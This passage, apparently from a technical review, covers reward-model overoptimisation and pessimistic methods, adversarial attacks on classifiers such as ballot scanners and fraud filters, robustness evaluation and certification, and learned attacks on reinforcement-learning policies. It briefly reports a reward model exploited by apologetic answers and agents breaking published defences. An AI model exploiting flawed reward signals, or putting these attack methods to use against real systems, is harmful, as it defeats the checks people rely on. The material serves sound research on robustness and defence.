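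Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in their tests. The scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found only modest scores, on texts so improbable that using the best of them for 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13 and add about 0.02 to the average score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe. Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur, as it does in the flawed-answer example, where no score exceeds 4.

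### Pessimism and coverage

The divergence penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, even where the reward is well known. Pessimism instead lowers each action's estimated value according to how poorly the data determine it, then ranks actions by these lowered estimates.

Suppose the shop has logs from two coupons that it gave out at random. The 400 customers with coupon A spent 12 euros on average, and the four with coupon B spent 15. If spending has a standard deviation of 10 euros, the standard errors are 0.5 euros for A and 5 for B. Coupon B has the higher average, but a pessimistic shop compares the values two standard errors below the averages. These are 11 euros for A and 5 for B, so it chooses A.

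Let $b(a)$ be a bound on the error of the estimate $\hat r(a)$, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest $\hat r(a)-b(a)$. If the bounds hold for every action, then for any action $a'$

$$r(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(a')-b(a')\ \ge\ r(a')-2b(a').$$

If $a'$ is the best action, regret is at most twice the uncertainty about $a'$. A shop that picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r$ can have regret of up to $b(a')+b(\hat a)$, and it may know almost nothing about $\hat a$.

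Coverage conditions express the same difference. For a target policy $\pi^*$ and logs from a policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C=\max_a\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}.$$

Pessimistic methods need $C$ to be small only for the policy they are meant to match, while ordinary methods need this for every policy they might choose. If the best coupon accounts for 1% of 10,000 records, $C$ is 100, the standard error of the coupon's estimated value is 1 euro, and the bound on regret is 4 euros. If the logs never contain the best coupon, $C$ is infinite, and the guarantee covers only the other coupons. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, under such a condition, a policy trained on an ordinary fit of the reward to comparisons can fail where one trained on a pessimistic fit succeeds.

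### Pessimism for language models

Developers cannot count the records for each possible answer of a language model, so they need another measure of uncertainty. One approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If the models' errors were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, all five models in an ensemble would overestimate the same answer only 3% of the time. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this approach in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. Ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small divergence penalty removed the rest.

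*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the comparisons, without a reward model. The combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for each policy's scale. To sample from the combined policy, the program draws an answer from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the lowest value to that policy's own value. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree. The method needs only single-policy coverage, although the proof assumes finite lists of prompts and answers. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary Direct Preference Optimization on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

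A third approach penalises unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ on typical answers. Its predictions should be poor on unusual answers, so best-of-$n$ picks the answer with the highest

$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\|P(y)-T(y)\|^2.$$

They trained $P$ only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the percentage correct at 512 answers per problem.

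| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

When answers were selected by the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers, then fell as more were added. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The penalty therefore helped partly by limiting the influence of a reward model whose scores were unreliable on these problems.

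### Learning from logs when actions have later effects

Offline reinforcement learning finds a policy from a fixed log, so it cannot explore behaviour missing from the data (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and the maximum may fall on an action that the log doesn't contain.

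Suppose the workshop's log contains only slow running, which is worth 6.0, and a neural network happens to rate fast running at 8. The next update sets the value of slow running to $0.6+0.9\times8=7.8$. The error has spread to slow running, even though the log covers it well, and nothing in the log corrects the error.

In 2020 Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

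$$\kappa\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{log}})\Big],$$

where $a_{\text{log}}$ is the logged action and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The first term is close to the highest estimate, so reducing the penalty lowers highly rated actions and raises the logged one. With estimates of 8 and 6, the slope is $0.88\kappa$ for fast running and $-0.88\kappa$ for slow running. Training therefore pushes the first down and the second up, and the push weakens once slow running has the higher estimate. The team reported final returns that were often two to five times those of earlier offline methods.

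If there are few enough states to count records, the analyst can instead subtract $b(s,a)$ inside the Bellman equation. The robust Bellman equation has a similar effect when its uncertainty sets are larger for actions with few records.

### Shared errors and missed improvements

Taking the minimum of several scores doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but that even these could be exploited because their members made similar errors. In the robot experiments, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer about as highly as successes, so the lower of their two scores would probably still reward that mistake.

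A penalty on unfamiliar answers does not discourage a flaw that is already common. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its runs before training, so a network trained on those runs would not classify the behaviour as unusual. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which are also not rare in a chatbot's output.

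Caution can also block real improvements. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the reference policy, because these methods also reject better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty has some of the same risk, since a correct solution reached by an uncommon route may look unfamiliar.

The shop faces this problem with coupon B. If B is worth 14 euros per customer, the shop would need about 45 records averaging 14 before B's lower estimate passed A's 11. If it always chooses the coupon with the higher lower estimate, it will keep giving out A and never collect those records. It could instead give B to 45 randomly chosen customers, which would cost about 180 euros in lost spending if B turned out to be worth only 8.

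## Testing and training classifiers against altered inputs

An attacker deliberately looks for a model's errors, whereas an optimiser can find them by accident while searching for high scores. Many systems act directly on a single prediction. A bank's filter blocks a payment that it classifies as fraud, and a counting machine records a vote when it classifies a bubble on the ballot as filled. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to mislead such classifiers, often by changes too slight for a person to notice.

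### Many small changes

Suppose a fraud filter multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by 0.01, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the payment if the score is above zero. A thief can change each input by at most 0.05. If he lowers all of them by that much, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.016. The thief could therefore get a payment with a score of 0.3 through the filter, while random changes of the same size would almost certainly leave it blocked.

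With 4,000 inputs, the coordinated shift would be four times as large and the random one only twice as large. Images are therefore especially exposed, because every pixel is an input. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, including a linear model with a weight for each pixel, to tell filled bubbles from blank ones in scans of 2,000 pixels. When the researchers changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, too little to see, the linear model classified every blank bubble in the test as filled.

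### Training on the worst change

Let $y$ be 1 for a fraudulent payment and −1 for an honest one. The margin $y(w^\top x+b)$ is positive when the filter is right. If the thief can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$, he can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. For any loss $\ell$ that falls as the margin grows,

$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\ell\Big(y(w^\top x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\Big).$$

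This is a robust counterpart with a box around each record, and training on it is the simplest form of adversarial training.

The formula also shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose each input averages 0.03 in fraudulent payments and −0.03 in honest ones. Together, 1,000 such weak inputs give a fraudulent payment an average score of 0.3. But each unit of weight adds 0.03 to the average margin and lets the thief subtract 0.05, so adversarial training sets these weights to zero. The filter must then rely on any stronger inputs it has, and it makes more mistakes on unaltered payments.

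For a neural network with parameters $\theta$ and loss $\mathcal L$, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big],$$

where the norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. It is usually either the largest change to any input or the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. No formula solves the inner maximum, so developers approximate it with projected gradient steps:

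$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal L(x+\delta_k,y;\theta)\big].$$

This version limits the change to each input separately. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input increases the loss. The attack moves every input by $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ reduces any total change larger than $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.02$, an input whose gradient stays positive has moved by 0.02 after one step, 0.04 after two, and 0.05 after three. One large step would be enough against the linear filter, but a neural network's gradient changes as the inputs move. The developer then updates $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered inputs, and repeats the process. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

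Duality made it possible to solve the inner problem of robust optimisation exactly. The gradient steps in adversarial training may miss the worst change to an input, so the training gives no guarantee, and only testing can show how well it worked.

### Current accuracy and its cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), these are two versions of the projected gradient attack, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with all 186 adversarially trained models on four of the leaderboard's lists. The table shows the most robust model on each list, with accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

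| Images and limit on the change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the network that made this kind of training standard. On the first list it scored 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack, while an ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. Models have improved a lot since then, although the newest one Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

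Part of the accuracy gap between adversarially trained models and the best ordinary models comes from differences in architecture. Where Bunzel could compare identical architectures, adversarially trained models were on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images under the 8/255 limit, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Whether the accuracy lost on unaltered images is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Suppose all errors are equally harmful and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every altered image. The robust model loses 5.9 points on unaltered images and gains 75 on altered ones, so it does better overall only if more than about 7% of images are altered. On ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. If an error on an altered input is a hundred times as harmful as any other, as it might be for a bank, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls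 below 0.1%.

All four models in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to a network that has already had adversarial training. The step replaces values close to their average with the average. Its gradient is zero for those values, which can make gradient-based attacks fail even if the network is no more robust. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it gives some protection against overestimating robustness in this way, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would be a better check.

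### How tests overstate robustness

Accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist. In the ballot experiments, the neural network ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy under a standard gradient attack even when the attack could change every pixel by the full 255 levels. No classifier can be that robust, because an attacker who can change pixels that much can replace a filled bubble with a blank one.

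The attack stalled because of rounding. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_je^{z_j}$. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is $p-y$, where $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For one image the scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The second probability was about $10^{-43}$, which the computer rounded to zero, so the gradient was exactly zero and the attack did not change the image. The attack did not stall on a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, because the second probability was about $10^{-16}$, which is large enough for an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

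Mahmood and colleagues then changed the attack to reduce the difference between the two scores directly, which avoids the rounding. The network's accuracy fell to 50% at 64 levels and to zero at 255. They had trained another version on borderline marks as well, which a real counting machine would have to read. The standard attack reduced this version's accuracy to 65% at 16 levels, while the repaired attack reduced it to zero at 4.

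Many defences in effect hide a network's gradients, although nobody had tried to do so in these networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven such defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a more recent example among defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker replaced them with approximations. Two models that reconstruct images more realistically lost little accuracy under the same attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

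A defence can also work only against the attacks its designers anticipated. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The training made the networks robust to patterns with other shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

### How to run a sound test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testing a defence only with existing attacks is of very limited use, because those attacks were built for other defences. An evaluator who follows their principles and adds the checks that would have caught the ballot error would proceed roughly as follows.

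1. State the threat model. The attacker should know everything about the defence except secrets that the owner can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Fresh random noise qualifies. A fixed vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
2. Design an adaptive attack, one built against this particular defence. The evaluator asks why existing attacks might fail and repairs them. If the defence is random, the attack can average gradients over many draws. If one step has no useful gradient, the attack can use a smooth approximation to it.
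3. Try an attack that uses no gradients. It should do no better than the gradient attack, since it has less information. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this check on several types of model and found hidden gradients in one of them.
4. Vary the budget. Accuracy should never rise when the attacker may change more. The standard attack on the second ballot network left 17% accuracy at 4 levels and 65% at 16, which was enough to show that the attack was failing.
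5. Remove the limit. Accuracy should fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.

The evaluator should also not count a slower attack as evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients* points out that a defence does not become more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

*RobustBench* describes adaptive attacks as valuable but time-consuming and impossible to standardise. Its leaderboard accepts only certain kinds of model, for which the paper considers fixed attacks accurate enough. It still invites adaptive tests, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. The leaderboard can therefore help a developer choose a model, but a bank that expects determined thieves needs a test designed for its own system.

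Language models may make such tests easier to run. AutoAdvExBench tested whether agents built on early-2025 models could read a defence's paper and code and then break it. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences simplified for teaching but only 13% of 51 defences from real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. Newer models may well do better, which would help both evaluators and attackers.

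### A certificate from random noise

Testing a classifier against attacks cannot prove that no attack will succeed, but randomised smoothing gives such a proof for a modified version of the classifier. The modified version makes many copies of the input, adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the original classifier returns class A on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The next step is to find how far an attacker can move $x$ before the majority changes.

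Let $S$ be the set of points that the original classifier assigns to A. Noise centred on $x$ falls in $S$ with probability $p$. The attacker moves the centre by a vector $\delta$ of Euclidean length $r$. The shape of $S$ is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst case, which is the shape that loses the most probability in the move. The ratio of the new density to the old at any point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of $\delta$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst $S$ therefore contains exactly the points up to some distance in that direction.

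For this set to have probability $p$, its edge must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, with $\Phi$ again the standard normal distribution function. The edge is only $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-r$ from the new centre, so class A keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

This is above one half whenever

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the bound that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. The bound can't be improved using $p$ alone, because a linear classifier attains it exactly.

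If black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 1.16 covers turning one white pixel of a ballot bubble black, but not two, which would be a change of Euclidean length 1.41. It also covers changing each of the bubble's 2,000 pixels by 0.026, or between 6 and 7 brightness levels. In a colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels and three values per pixel, the same radius covers changing every value by less than one level.

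The developer has to estimate $p$ by sampling and use a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.993 and the radius is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies are classified as A, the radius is 1.9, but the certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network. More noise does not always increase the radius, because it also hides the image. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 lowered $p$ from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius would shrink to 1.04.

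### Bounds and probabilities

Bound propagation certifies the original classifier without adding noise. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every value inside the network, layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of their centres $c$, the outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The classifier passes if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

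The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units inside a network both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct class's lead is the first unit's value minus the second's, plus 0.1. The true lead is always 0.1. Bound propagation treats the units as independent and computes a lead between −0.1 and 0.3, so it cannot certify the classifier. Rectangular sets in planning were too cautious for the same reason. If the input is between 0.48 and 0.52, the computed lead is between 0.06 and 0.14, which is enough to certify the classifier. More precise methods track linear relations between units but require more computation.

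Bound propagation works well for limits on each pixel, and its guarantees are certain apart from rounding errors. But the ranges widen with every layer, so large networks often get no useful certificate unless the developer trained them to keep the ranges narrow. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it naturally certifies against changes measured by Euclidean distance, and its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

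Probabilistic robustness is a weaker standard. It asks how often the prediction stays correct when the changes are random:

$$\Pr_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The thief can easily get a fraudulent payment with a score of 0.1 approved, but random changes of 0.05 to each input would do so less than once in 400 million attempts. Random testing would hardly ever find this weakness. Carlini and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. Probabilistic robustness is a sensible measure for a sensor with random noise, but it is almost useless for judging how well a classifier resists a thief who chooses the changes deliberately.

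Adversarial training often improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, but the specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered inputs. Some of these specialised methods minimise the conditional value at risk of the loss under random changes.

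### Changes outside the set

A certificate covers only the changes in its chosen set. A barely noticeable rotation can move an image far outside a radius of 1.16. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested classifiers on distortions such as snow. Random snowfall barely affected them, but even light snow caused confident errors when an optimiser placed the flakes. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius.

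The chosen set of changes may also include some that should change the classifier's answer. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

A real attacker often has no reason to keep his changes small. A thief who wants a bank to approve his payment doesn't need it to resemble any particular honest payment. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus software by appending text from a video game. The same year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used a few stickers on the road to steer a Tesla on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane. Both were research demonstrations against commercial products, and neither relied on tiny changes spread over the whole input.

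People can also recognise images despite many large changes that fool classifiers. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, six people recognised more than 93% of photographs under heavy geometric patterns, while most of the models compared often became much less accurate even under faint ones. *Ares* (2022) reports that many organisations in an earlier survey knew about adversarial examples but found the threat "futuristic", and attributes this view partly to the unconvincing threat models in most research.

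Carlini and colleagues (2019) concede that limits on the norm of input changes do not match real threats well. They defend these limits because the limits make robustness measurable, and because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

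The ballot study gives some reason to doubt that the condition is strictly necessary. With changes of up to 16 levels, the digital attack made all six classifiers read every blank bubble as filled. The researchers then printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them and removed the printing noise with another network. The linear model still misread every bubble, but two of the neural networks misread none. However, the attack was not designed to withstand printing or noise removal, and a better-designed one might survive both. Failing the digital test therefore indicated a risk but did not prove that a dishonest ballot printer could succeed.

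An attack with a low success rate can still change a close decision. Suppose one candidate has 45% of the votes, another has 43%, and 12% of voters leave the race blank. A dishonest printer alters the second candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the machine reads one in ten of the empty ones as filled. The second candidate gains 1.2 points from blank ballots. One in ten of the first candidate's voters appears to have voted for both candidates, and if 30% of those submit the ballot anyway, the first candidate loses 1.35 points because those votes don't count. The second candidate now wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, although the classifier was 90% accurate under attack, better than any model in the RobustBench table.

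Mahmood and colleagues attacked standard research models, not the software in any real counting machine. The altered bubbles still look blank to people, so a hand count of the paper ballots would reveal the true result. But a hand recount often takes place when the margin is below half a point, and the false lead of 0.55 points is just above that.

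## Policies that act on altered observations

A controller reads its sensors repeatedly, and each action it takes changes the situation it will read next. An attacker who can falsify the readings at every step can therefore build up to a failure that no single false reading would cause. Errors do not build up this way in a ballot machine, which reads each bubble once, because an error on one ballot does not affect the next.

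Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall and needs 19 m to stop. It brakes when its sensor reads 20 m. If an attacker adds 2 m to every reading, the vehicle brakes 18 m from the wall and crashes. Braking at a reading of 22 m prevents this, but then the vehicle brakes 24 m from the wall if the readings are 2 m too low.

| Rule | Readings 2 m too high | Correct readings | Readings 2 m too low |
|---|---|---|---|
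| Brake at 20 m | Crashes | Stops 1 m from the wall | Stops 3 m away |
| Brake at 22 m | Stops 1 m away | Stops 3 m away | Stops 5 m away |

### False readings and true states

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process for such problems. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added set $B(s)$ of readings that the attacker can produce when the true state is $s$. In each period, the attacker picks a reading $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on $\hat s$. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state $s$. For the vehicle, $B(s)$ contains every distance within 2 m of the true one.

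When the dynamics are uncertain, as they were for the workshop, the agent doesn't know what its action will lead to, but it does know its state, so it can choose the best action for each state separately. The vehicle can't do this, because a reading of 20 m could mean 18 m or 22 m, and a policy that uses only the current reading must act the same way in both cases.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a memoryless policy that is best from every state, but there may be no such policy when an attacker can alter the observations. Suppose an obstacle lies 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of the vehicle's path, and the attacker can make either position look like the other. Always steering right avoids an obstacle on the left but hits one on the right, and always steering left does the opposite, so each policy is the best possible from one starting state and the worst possible from the other.

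No policy can guarantee the best result from both starting states. Let $p$ be the probability of steering right after a reading of "left", and $q$ the probability after a reading of "right". In the worst case, the vehicle avoids an obstacle on the left with probability $\min(p,q)$ and one on the right with probability $1-\max(p,q)$. These probabilities add up to at most one, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each starting state.

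### The strongest attack is a learning problem

Once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of his own. His actions are the false readings, and his reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the strongest attack satisfies

$$v(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this result to build a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses the false readings. The attacker must be able to run the policy many times but doesn't need access to its internals.

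Simpler attacks choose each false reading for its immediate effect, for example by picking the one that changes the action most. Against the vehicle that brakes at 20 m, such an attack would subtract 2 m when the true distance is 22 m, making the vehicle brake instead of driving on. This is the largest possible change of action, but the vehicle stops safely, 3 m from the wall. An attacker who plans ahead adds 2 m at that point, which has no immediate effect because the vehicle drives on either way. The attacker keeps adding 2 m to each reading until the vehicle is too close to stop.

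The table compares attacks on four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat running figure. The attacker could change each number the policy observes by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task. The returns shown are averages for policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Learned attack |
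|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |

Random noise had almost no effect on the Ant policy, but the learned attack made the robot move backwards, so a developer who tested only with random noise would miss this failure.

The weakness can occur without neural networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target and several traps. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target.

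### Four defences

**Smoothness penalties** discourage the policy from reacting to small changes in the reading. During training the developer subtracts from the objective

$$\kappa\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions of actions and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The penalty depends only on how much the action changes, so it makes no distinction between braking too early and braking too late. With a strong penalty the vehicle would brake gently from far away and lose time on every trip. For Hopper, the largest penalty that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried cut the return without attack to 1,436, and no strength of penalty did as well under attack as their own method.

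In **alternating training**, the developer trains the attacker against the current policy, then the policy against the current attacker, and repeats. If the attacker adds 2 m to the distance reading, a vehicle that needs to brake at 20 m would learn to brake at a reading of 22 m. But the process can cycle. If the attacker switched to subtracting 2 m, the vehicle might learn to brake at a reading of 18 m, and it would then crash when the attacker started adding again. The developer therefore needs to test the finished policy against newly trained attackers.

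**Worst-case value estimates** avoid training an attacker. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that the attacker can provoke in state $s$. The developer trains a second value estimate to satisfy

$$\underline Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\min_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

and uses it to improve the policy. When the vehicle that brakes at 20 m is really 20 m from the wall, the attacker can provoke either braking or driving on, so the worst-case estimate includes the crash even if no crash occurred in training. For a neural network, finding $\Omega(s)$ exactly is usually too hard. Developers bound it with methods like those that certify classifiers, and a loose bound makes the policy too cautious.

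Memory lets the policy check readings against each other. Suppose a sensor that can be off by up to 2 m reads 30 m, the vehicle drives 1 m closer, and the sensor then reads 25 m. Based on the first reading, the true distance is now between 27 and 31 m. Based on the second, it is between 23 and 27 m, so it must be 27 m. An attacker can still mislead this vehicle, but only with consistent errors, such as always adding 2 m. A policy trained against that attacker can learn to subtract the 2 m. On the small grid, a policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of a fixed attacker.

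Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the agent with median robustness. Each cell below shows the average return without attack, then the lowest average return across six types of attack, which included hundreds of trained attackers.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
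| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Alternating, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| All three | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

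Memory alone helped little, since training without an attacker doesn't teach a policy to check its readings. Alternating training did badly on Ant without a smoothness penalty. Ant's policy observes 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots, so an attacker can combine many more small changes. Combining memory, alternating training and a smoothness penalty gave the highest return under attack on every task. An older method that trained on weak attacks had a return of 291 on Hopper, less than half that of ordinary training.

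As with classifiers, these results are only upper limits on performance in the true worst case. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also tested a newer attack, in which a trained attacker chooses how to change the policy's action and a gradient step finds an altered observation that causes that change. A Walker2d policy trained with a smoothness penalty still earned 3,356 under the 2021 attack, but 997 under the newer one.

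### Why robust training lowers returns

In theory, a policy can be robust to attack without performing worse when there is no attack. If every reading the attacker can produce has the same best action as the true state, the policy that is best without attack is also best under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that most practical tasks are close to this case. The vehicle is an exception, because between 18 and 22 m a small error in the reading changes its best action.

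They then trained policies directly against the strongest attacker and found that returns without attack fell by 32% to 72%. They attribute this to the attacker making good policies hard to reach by small steps. For example, a policy that keeps a vehicle parked is perfectly robust. To reach a policy that drives and brakes in time, training may have to pass through policies that drive but crash under attack. Following the gradient of the worst-case return then leads back to the parked policy. In a problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

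BARPO mixes ordinary training with training against a weaker attacker, which looks for the altered observation that most changes the distribution of actions. The table again shows returns without attack and under the most damaging of six attacks, for the median of 17 agents. WocaR combines worst-case value estimates with a smoothness penalty.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
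| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
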